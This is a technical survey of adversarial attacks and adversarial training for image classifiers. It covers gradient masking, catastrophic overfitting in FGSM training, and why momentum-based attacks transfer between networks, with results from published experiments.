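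*An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared five attacks that work without exact gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In the standard setting, the two that searched only corners were consistently the most effective. Of these two, Moon and colleagues' method did best on adversarially trained networks, while the Square attack, which changes randomly chosen square blocks, did best on undefended ones. At especially small radii, however, a method that could use the whole cube worked better. It fits a linear or quadratic model to the losses it has observed, and such a model is likely to be more accurate over a small region.

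### Smooth perturbations

Attackers can also restrict the pattern of a perturbation. The discrete cosine transform, used in JPEG compression, represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the image, and high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel. An attacker who uses only low frequencies has far fewer numbers to choose, and the perturbation looks smooth.

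Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how much this restriction weakens a white-box attack that looks for small perturbations. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Numbers the attacker can choose | Average squared change per pixel value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (no restriction) | 0.000028 | 100.0% |
| 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100.0% |
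| 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

Keeping one sixty-fourth of the numbers made the average squared change 2.5 times as large, or the perturbation about 1.6 times as long. Tighter restrictions also reduced the success rate. With exact gradients, the attack already found small perturbations in the full set, so the restriction could only make it less effective.

The same kind of restriction helped an attacker who had to estimate the gradient. Guo and colleagues modified NES to use only random changes from the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, a quarter of all the waves. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 and 100,000 queries, the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6% and the average number of queries fell from 31,879 to 17,558.

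A better estimate of the gradient helps explain the improvement. If an attacker measures the slope of the loss in n random perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space, the estimate captures on average n/d of the gradient's squared length. If the attacker instead chooses the n directions from a smaller space with d′ dimensions, which contains a share q of the gradient's squared length, the estimate captures on average qn/d′. The restriction therefore improves the estimate whenever q is greater than d′/d. For example, if a quarter of the waves contain half of the gradient's squared length, restricting the search to those waves doubles the share captured with the same number of queries.

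A smaller set of perturbations helps an attack only if it keeps enough of the effective ones, so reducing the number of dimensions isn't enough by itself. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted MI-FGSM to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, keeping the same number each time. Low frequencies always worked best.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the benefit of restricting an attack to low frequencies depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the restriction raised the success rate of a single-step white-box attack. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, and the restriction no longer helped. The restriction did help at ten steps when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. In white-box tests on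 an undefended network, the unrestricted attack did better. The researchers suggest that adversarial training had left the defended network vulnerable to low-frequency changes, so the restriction directed the attack towards that weakness.

They found no such weakness in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Ten-step attacks succeeded on 54.6% of images without a restriction, 46.4% when limited to the lowest 16 of 32 frequencies in each direction, and 26.5% when limited to the lowest four. These rates probably include the about 12.9% of test images that the network misclassified without an attack, so the restriction may have weakened the attack even more than these rates indicate.

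### When a higher loss leaves the label unchanged

We can use the gap inequality for losses to tell which attack reaches the higher loss, but the attacker's goal is a wrong label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example.

A version of their example uses ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight wrong classes 0.10 each. The cross-entropy loss is about 2.21, but the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, although the loss is only about 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation and fails.

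A perfect maximiser could therefore succeed at a small radius and fail at a larger one, if the lower-loss perturbation were in both sets and the higher-loss one were only in the larger set. A success rate that falls as the radius grows still proves that the attack is missing adversarial examples, but the choice of loss could be responsible. The loss is unlikely to be the main reason for FGSM's fall on Inception v3, because I-FGSM used the same loss and reached 100%.

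Robey and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The margin is positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Apart from exact ties, an attack that maximised the margin perfectly would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, so its success rate could not fall as the radius grows. In practice, their attack maximises the margin for each wrong class separately and keeps the best result. On robust CIFAR-10 networks, it matched AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

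An iterative attack's goal can matter as much as its radius. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on the undefended Inception v3, I-FGSM with a radius of 16 left 25.9% of images correctly classified, while the iterative attack towards the least likely class left 23.3% with a radius of only 2. At equal radii, the two attacks used the same step size and number of gradients and differed only in the loss they optimized.

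### When the norms differ

In all the comparisons so far, one feasible set lies inside the other. Feasible sets defined by different norms are often not nested, so their radii can't be compared directly. But an ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ cube of radius ε if the ball's radius is at least ε√N, where N is the number of pixel values.

Dong and colleagues used an ℓ2 ball of radius 16√N. It contains the ℓ∞ cube of radius 16 from their main experiments, and only the cube's corners touch the ball's surface. This allows a comparison between a single-step attack in the ball and an iterative attack in the smaller cube. The success rates cover only images that the networks originally classified correctly.

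| Network | One ℓ2 gradient step in the ball | I-FGSM in the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 76.2% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 63.1% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 60.4% | 99.6% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 75.1% | 98.6% |

Every perturbation that I-FGSM used was also within the limit of the single-step ℓ2 attack. On Inception v3, the single-step attack therefore missed an adversarial example within its limit for 23.8% of the images. If the ℓ2 radius were 8√N, the ball would not contain the cube's corners, so the same success rates would not prove that the single-step attack had missed any adversarial examples within its limit.

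## Models that defeat single-step attacks but not iterative ones

Single-step attacks miss many adversarial examples even on undefended networks. Adversarial training with a single-step attack can make that attack miss nearly all of them. The network then looks robust, although an iterative attack still fools it on almost every image.

Kurakin and colleagues observed this in 2016 when they adversarially trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet. In each training batch, they perturbed half the images with a single step towards the least likely class, using a new radius between 0 and 16 for each image. The table shows accuracy on all 50,000 validation images, with a radius of 16 for both attacks.

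| Training | Clean | Single step | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| On single-step perturbations | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

The training recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the single-step attack but almost none of the accuracy lost to its iterative version, I-FGSM. Under I-FGSM, the trained network classified 23.2% of images correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary network's 25.9%.

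### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training is meant to reduce the highest loss in the feasible set. Single-step training replaces that maximum with the loss at the point the step reaches. The network's weights determine both the loss at each point and, through the gradient, which point the step reaches.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that a flexible enough network can minimise the training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, or it can develop a gradient that leads the single-step attack to a harmless point while high-loss perturbations remain nearby. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients don't help attacks find them.

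A loss with one input and a radius of 1 shows how little has to change. If L(u) = u, FGSM moves from 0 to 1 and reaches a loss of 1. Now reverse the slope in a tiny region around the starting point:

L(u) = u − 2·clip(u, −0.01, 0.01)

Here clip limits u to values between −0.01 and 0.01. The slope is −1 inside that interval and 1 everywhere else. FGSM now moves to u = −1, where the loss is −0.98, but the highest loss it could reach has fallen only from 1 to 0.98. A completely flat loss would be robust, but FGSM's loss on it would be 0, so it scores worse than the bent loss by the measure that single-step training uses.

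### Label leaking

In this example, FGSM lowers the loss. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same thing on ImageNet when they used FGSM for both training and testing. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, but 87.0% of FGSM images with a radius of 16 and 88.7% with a radius of 8.

A network can defeat FGSM through label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single sign step is so simple that the network can learn to recognise the result and get information about the label from the perturbation. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the version perturbed without it.

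The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack, or a single-step attack that doesn't need the true label. A network trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 72.0% accurate under attack. They therefore recommend using the network's own predicted label instead of the true one when testing with a single step. That prevents leaking, but the network with 73.9% accuracy in the first table was also trained and tested without true labels, and it still failed against the iterative attack.

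Label leaking can also be too weak to notice. A re-examination of the handwritten-digit classifier from the original FGSM paper found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than the leaks corrected, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy.

### A random step around the bad gradient

To look for gradient masking in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, Tramèr and colleagues compared a single step towards the least likely class with an iterative attack on 1,000 images. On an undefended Inception v3, the single step reached on average 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found. On Kurakin and colleagues' network it reached 7%, and the average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient on their network was longer on average than on the undefended one (0.17 compared with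 0.10), but it pointed in a poor direction.

The random first step they proposed avoids this gradient. In their test, the attack changed every pixel value by half the radius in a random direction, then took a gradient sign step of the same size. The table shows error rates on 10,000 images with a radius of 16, including images that the networks misclassified without an attack (about 22%).

| Attack | Gradients | Undefended Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 |
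|---|---|---|---|
| One full step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half step, then gradient half step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient half steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained network, a random first step worked better than one based on the gradient. The same is true in the one-input example, where two gradient half steps go from 0 to −0.5 and back to 0. A random half step goes to 0.5 half the time, and the next step then reaches 1, where the loss is highest. The result doesn't hold for every masked network, though. On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, two gradient steps produced a 41.6% error rate, compared with 37.5% when the first step was random.

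Testing perturbations on a second network helps to distinguish a network that resists perturbations from one that produces weak ones. Perturbations computed on the undefended Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.1% for those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the perturbations computed on Inception v3 weaker.

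Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. A small network trained this way on handwritten digits had over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other, fixed networks whose gradients the network in training cannot change. This reduced the masking. The loss caused by a single-step attack rose from 7% of the loss caused by an iterative attack to 13% or 18%, depending on which fixed networks they used. Iterative white-box attacks still worked about as well as before.

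### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can appear suddenly, after single-step training has worked well for many epochs (passes through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a radius of 8/255, it appeared on the test set within a single epoch, around epoch 23.

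| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the gradient at an image could be used to predict the gradients elsewhere in the feasible set, but afterwards it had almost no predictive value.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the same kind of collapse at shorter intervals. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness fell only afterward. In a run with weights saved every 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, about a quarter of an epoch apart, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. This makes sense if FGSM's perturbations had become nearly harmless, because the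 network was then in effect training on clean images.

The perturbations can even raise accuracy. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) report that collapsed CIFAR-10 networks averaged 84.5% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. When they applied FGSM only to the images that the networks already classified correctly, overall accuracy was 84.4%. FGSM therefore made almost none of the correct predictions wrong and corrected about two thirds of the wrong ones, much as in label leaking.

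Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced a collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four filters, small grids of weights applied across the image. During FGSM training with a radius of 10/255, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel-to-pixel noise, and its weights grew much larger than those of the other filters. On a clean image, most of this filter's ReLUs were off. Adding faint random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely.

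Suppose the filter applies to 100 patches of an image with equal output weights. If one ReLU is on for the clean image and 50 are on for the noisy one, the cosine between the two gradients is at most 1/√50, or about 0.14. Setting the filter to zero raised the network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deeper networks, the researchers could not find individual filters responsible.

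### Too little variety or too long a step?

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training can work if the step does not start from the original image. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

| Starting point in training | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
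| Random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |

The first and last methods always move every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to this restricted set of perturbations, and that more varied ones prevent the collapse.

Later experiments count against this. Training on PGD perturbations moved to the corners, described earlier, produced robust networks even though every perturbation was at the edge. Random starts also only delay the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes FGSM training without random starts that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust.

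Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a different reason why random starts help, which is that they shorten the perturbation. With a random start, a step of size α and clipping to the radius ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255, whereas FGSM changes every value by 8/255. For α = 16/255 it is exactly 8/255, so the advantage disappears, as it does in the last row of the table. The linear approximation tends to be more accurate for a shorter perturbation.

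If this explanation is right, a shorter step should work without any randomness. In the early-stopping experiment described earlier, shortening the step to 7/255 raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%. Random starts with steps of 10/255 gave almost the same accuracy, 45.60%, so randomness seems to have contributed little beyond the shorter length.

Length can't be the whole explanation either. The perturbations of N-FGSM, the noisy single-step attack described earlier, are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's if the noise is uniform and unrelated to the gradient's signs. Yet *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods and found that training with N-FGSM gave 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.3% for plain FGSM. The gradient at a noisy point may be a better guide than the gradient at the original image, as Tramèr and colleagues found.

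The best evidence that local linearity matters comes from changing it directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even at a radius of 32/255, or in a separate 200-epoch run. Training that instead used random starts and steps of 1.25ε collapsed to 0% robust accuracy at a radius of 10/255. The penalty made training about three times slower.

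### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim and colleagues found images that a collapsed network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, but misclassified somewhere in between. The two-variable loss u − 2u² + 0.5v behaves the same way if an attack needs a loss of at least 0.25 to succeed. FGSM with a radius of 1 ends at a loss of −0.5 and fails, but a step of 0.375 in the same direction reaches 0.281.

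They define distortion as the share of images with such a vulnerable interval, among those classified correctly both before the attack and after the full step. In one training run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared around epoch 45, when robustness recovered, and returned when robustness collapsed again after epoch 72. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never showed distortion.

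This close match doesn't show that distortion starts the collapse, since both could result from the loss becoming more curved. But it does point to a gap in single-step training with FGSM, which never uses the points along the step. Kim and colleagues address this by testing a few of those points and training on the first one that fools the network. With three points, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 33.9%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary training with random starts and 40.5% for training with 7-step PGD.

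Kim and colleagues also trained a network with one radius for all images, set in each epoch to the average perturbation length that their method had chosen. This network still collapsed, which suggests that choosing a length for each image mattered, and not only the average length.

Checking a single line through the feasible set may leave weaknesses elsewhere in the set. In Pan and Yao's tests, a network trained with this method had 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack. This 13-point gap is more than twice the gap for LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training.

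### What changes inside the network

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed network to a backdoored one, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. They report that the FGSM perturbations of a collapsed network contain weak patterns common to images of the same class, and that the network relies on these patterns to identify the class. This is a more detailed version of the label-leaking explanation. Fine-tuning collapsed networks on clean images restored some robustness, but they soon collapsed again. Penalizing weights far from their layer's average made training more stable.

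*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This could result from relying on class-specific patterns, so it doesn't show what causes the collapse.

Pan disputes that the collapse happens because it lowers the training loss. Pan compared a network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which stayed robust during the collapse. Moving gradually from the average to the collapsed weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% in either direction, and the collapsed weights did not have a lower loss. Pan concludes that the weights drift away because the training loss hardly changes in that direction and so does not pull them back.

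The training setup may have hidden part of the effect because it used strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class well below 1. With ten classes and the usual definition, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, and giving every class the same probability produces a loss of 2.30. If the loss is 1.8, a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of the range between those two values, so it is not negligible.

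Pan's own remedy failed with plain FGSM training, which also suggests that this training involves more than random drift. The remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Without a cap on resets, it reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs of plain FGSM training. Pan acknowledges that the drift there has a consistent direction that also affects the average. Tramèr and colleagues' account, in which single-step training favours a misleading gradient, would explain such a direction.

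### How well the cures work

Pan and Yao tested the methods with the same architecture and training schedule. The table shows averages over three runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
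| LIET | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

All five networks used averaged weights. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, so the FGSM figure does not show how low robustness fell by the end of training.

The best single-step training methods are now almost as good as multi-step training on this task and take less than half the time. Some single-step methods remain unreliable. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, had a standard deviation of 25 points in its accuracy under AutoAttack across three runs. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.6%.

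Pan's resets worked better with a training method that combines two penalties on such differences. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none of the four runs with resets did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, and Pan calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

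### When a single step beats an iterative attack

The collapsed networks above follow the usual ranking, since PGD fools them far more often than FGSM does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains how to interpret the opposite result. An iterative white-box attack should do better than a single-step one, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local optimum. This is one of the paper's five warning signs that a defence is interfering with gradients:

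- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- The success rate does not rise with the radius.

The paper examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

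The first sign shows that the iterative search missed adversarial examples that the single-step attack found, but not why it missed them. The step size may be too small, the attack may have too few steps, or it may need a random start. On the cubic loss described earlier, FGSM reached a loss of 20 while I-FGSM stopped at a local maximum of 4, even though no defence was involved. An attacker can avoid the reversal by running both attacks and keeping the better result for each image, but that doesn't fix the iterative search.

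The sign also does not show whether the network is robust, because a better iterative attack might fool it on every image or on only a few more. The rule applies only to white-box attacks, not to transfer attacks.

A model can show the expected ranking and still have misleading gradients, and the paper notes that these signs may not cover every case of masking. In Kurakin and colleagues' trained Inception v3, the iterative attack was far more successful than the single step, yet the gradient at the original image was badly misleading. The second sign appears there when the white-box attack used for comparison is the single step, but not when it is the iterative attack. Perturbations from an undefended Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate, compared with 26.6% for the white-box single step and 98.5% for the iterative attack.

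A weak iterative attack can fail to reveal the problem. As one of Pan's networks collapsed, its accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, but 10-step PGD fooled it on most images.

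## Momentum and attacks on models the attacker cannot see

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source model and uses it against a target model they cannot see. A single-step attack sometimes works better on the target than an iterative attack that works far better on the source.

Kurakin and colleagues found this in 2016 with two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They used one network to perturb 1,000 ImageNet images, with a radius of 16. They kept only the images on which the attack had turned that network's correct prediction into a wrong one, and counted how many of these the second network also misclassified.

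| Attack | Error rate on the source | Successful examples that transfer | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The attack that nearly always fooled the source model least often fooled other models. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice against a model the attacker cannot see.

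The last column makes the case for FGSM look weaker. It covers all 1,000 images, including the roughly 22% that such a network misclassifies without an attack. If the network still misclassifies those images under attack, FGSM fooled the source on about 43% of all images and I-FGSM on about 56%. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives successful transfers on about 24% of all images for FGSM and 26% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM had enough additional successes on the source to make up for the smaller share that transferred. The transfer rate matters to an attacker who can discard images that fail on the source, while the error rate matters to one who has to use every image.

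FGSM was clearly better against the target under a stricter definition of an error, which requires the correct label to be missing from the network's five most probable classes. By that measure, the target's error rate was 28% under FGSM and 17% under I-FGSM. The source's error rate was 46% under FGSM and 76% under I-FGSM.

Dong and colleagues avoided both complications by using 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly and counting all of them in the results. FGSM perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, and I-FGSM perturbations did so on 22.8%, although I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself on every image. FGSM did better in ten of the 12 pairings of four undefended networks, but its average lead was only about four percentage points. Under an ℓ2 limit, the single-step and iterative attacks each did better in six pairings.

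### How MI-FGSM works

MI-FGSM starts from the original image with a running sum of gradients, g₀ = 0, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and divide it by its ℓ1 norm, nₜ = ∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y)‖₁.
2. Add the result to the running sum, gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + nₜ.
3. Step along the signs of the sum, δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

The division in the first line gives every gradient the same total size. Dong and colleagues added it because gradient sizes varied between steps, and a few large gradients could otherwise dominate the sum. In the second line, the decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. The attack is I-FGSM when μ is 0, and the sum weights all the gradients equally when μ is 1.

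A large μ turns the attack back into FGSM. Suppose μ is 2 and a pixel's normalised gradient has the same size at every step. At the tenth step, the first gradient has a weight of 512 and the other nine have a combined weight of 511, so the first always determines the sign of the update. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0, which gives the iterative attack without momentum, to 2 on Inception v3 and found that the attack transferred best when μ was about 1.

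Momentum helps when the gradient points the wrong way for a short stretch. Suppose an attack changes one input in steps of 1, starting at position 0, and the gradient's signs at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 are +, +, − and +. I-FGSM moves to 1 and then alternates between 2 and 1 forever. With μ = 1, the running sum is 1 after the first gradient and 2 after the second. The negative gradient at position 2 reduces it to 1, which is still positive, so the attack continues to 3 and then 4. If the sign at position 3 were also negative, the sum would fall to zero and the attack would turn back at the next step.

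The same persistence does harm when the gradient reverses for good reason. On the two-variable loss u − 2u² + 0.5v, with a radius of 0.6 and three steps of 0.2, I-FGSM turned u back at the third step and reached a loss of 0.42. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 does not turn back in time:

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum | New point | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.22 |
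| 2 | (0.29, 0.71) | (0.95, 1.05) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.55, 0.45) | (0.41, 1.50) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.18 |

It ends exactly where FGSM does. A fourth step would bring u back to 0.4, because the sum for u would then be negative.

### What momentum gains

I-FGSM already succeeded on nearly every image in Dong and colleagues' white-box tests, so momentum's benefit appeared when adversarial images made on one network were tested on another. Images made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with MI-FGSM, compared with 22.8% with I-FGSM. Across the 12 pairings of undefended networks, the average success rate was 28.6% for FGSM, 24.2% for I-FGSM and 52.4% for MI-FGSM.

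Momentum also lets an attack reach the same success rate with a smaller radius. Dong and colleagues found that success against an unseen ResNet v2-152 grew roughly linearly with the radius for all three attacks, and grew fastest for MI-FGSM. At a radius of 16, FGSM succeeded on 25.3% of images and MI-FGSM on 35.6%. If success is proportional to the radius, MI-FGSM would match FGSM's 25.3% at a radius of about 11.

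Attacking several source networks at once helped iterative attacks even more. In another test, Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three networks, computed perturbations on the average, and used them to attack a fourth network.

| Unseen target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
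| ResNet v2-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

The usual ranking returned here, and I-FGSM beat FGSM on every target even without momentum. FGSM also had no advantage when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. With six source models and a very large radius of 48, it succeeded on 0.5% of images against an unseen Inception v3, compared with 9.0% for I-FGSM and 17.6% for MI-FGSM.

### Overfitting to the source

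Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the source model's particular weights. Dong and colleagues developed the same idea by comparing an attack to training. In their comparison, the source model corresponds to the training data, the perturbation to the model being trained, and transfer to performance on new data.

The two-variable loss shows how this could happen. Let the source's loss be u − 2u² + 0.5v as before, and let the target's loss be u − 0.5u² + 0.5v, which has the same gradient at the start but curves less. On the target, I-FGSM's perturbation, (0.2, 0.6), gives a loss of 0.48, while the perturbation that FGSM and MI-FGSM both reach, (0.6, 0.6), gives 0.72. I-FGSM reversed direction in u because of curvature that is much weaker in the target. If the target curved as sharply as the source, I-FGSM would have reached the higher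 loss.

Results from attacks that use several source networks support this explanation. Averaging three networks reduces the influence of a bend that only one of them has. Against Inception v4, I-FGSM's success rate rose from 22.8% with its best single source to 61.0% with three sources, while FGSM's rose only from 28.2% to 39.9%. If computing more gradients were harmful in itself, adding sources should not have helped I-FGSM so much more than FGSM.

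Overfitting can explain why I-FGSM does worse than FGSM, but not why MI-FGSM does better than both. One possibility is that the two networks share lasting changes in the gradient more often than brief ones. Momentum damps brief changes and eventually follows lasting ones.

### Local maxima or longer perturbations

Dong and colleagues also say that momentum works because it carries the attack past poor local maxima. They describe these as exceptional regions, found around an image in one network but not in others. "Poor" must mean poor for transfer, since I-FGSM's maxima were high enough to fool Inception v3 on every image. As evidence, they measured the cosine between successive perturbations and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This confirms that momentum makes the direction steadier, but it doesn't show that the attack has escaped a maximum.

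They also mention the simpler possibility that a steadier direction makes the perturbation longer in the ℓ2 norm, and longer perturbations may transfer better. The difference in length could be large, because with their step size a pixel value changes by the full 16 only if all ten steps go the same way. If the signs were random, it would typically change by about 5.

Later measurements are consistent with this. Tao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with a radius of 8/255 and used the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, to measure how much each attack altered the images. The distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM, so the attack with momentum used much more of the change that the radius allowed.

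Perturbation length can't fully explain transfer, however. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full radius, so no perturbation under the same ℓ∞ limit can be appreciably longer, yet MI-FGSM transferred nearly twice as well. In Tao and colleagues' tests, a larger distance didn't always mean better transfer either. The RAP attack had a distance of 68.0 and fooled an unseen Inception v3 on 50.3% of images, while PGN had a distance of 56.4 and fooled it on 59.5%.

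### Interactions between pixels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, trace poor transfer to cooperation between parts of a perturbation. They divide the perturbation into units, which may be single pixels or larger regions, and let v(S) be the rise in the source's loss when the attacker applies only the units in a set S. The interaction between units a and b is then the average of

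v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

over sets S of other units. Suppose that a alone raises the loss by 1, b alone raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5. With no other units, the interaction is 3. A target on which the two units don't cooperate would lose that part of the gain.

For a quadratic loss, the interaction between two pixels is Hₐᵦδₐδᵦ, where Hₐᵦ is their entry in the Hessian. FGSM computes one gradient at the original image, which does not reveal these entries, so it cannot choose signs that make the products positive. An iterative attack can, because its later gradients depend on the changes it has already made.

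Zhang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks and transfer less well. They attribute this to the runner-up class (the most probable class after the correct one), which may differ between networks. They also prove that twelve methods for improving transfer, including momentum, reduce interactions.

The twelve methods share an effect, but that effect may not be the reason they work. Better evidence is that an attack that penalises interactions directly also transferred better, although the penalty may change other properties of the perturbation. The theorem about multi-step attacks can't hold for every choice of source, since I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in all four tests with three sources.

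### Flat maxima

An attack that ends at a sharp maximum of the source model's loss may transfer poorly because the target model's loss will be slightly different. Suppose each model's loss falls by cs²/2 at a distance s from its peak, where c is the curvature. If the two peaks are 0.1 apart, a perturbation at the source's peak leaves the target's loss 0.5 below its maximum when c is 100, but only 0.02 below when c is 4.

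Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, use this argument to design RAP. Instead of maximising the loss at one point, RAP maximises the lowest loss in a neighbourhood:

maximise over δ the minimum over n of L(x + δ + n, y)

Here n is a second perturbation with its own limit, usually 16/255 in the tests. At each step, the attack first searches for the n that lowers the loss most, then computes the gradient there and uses it to update δ. The inner search makes every step take several times as much computation.

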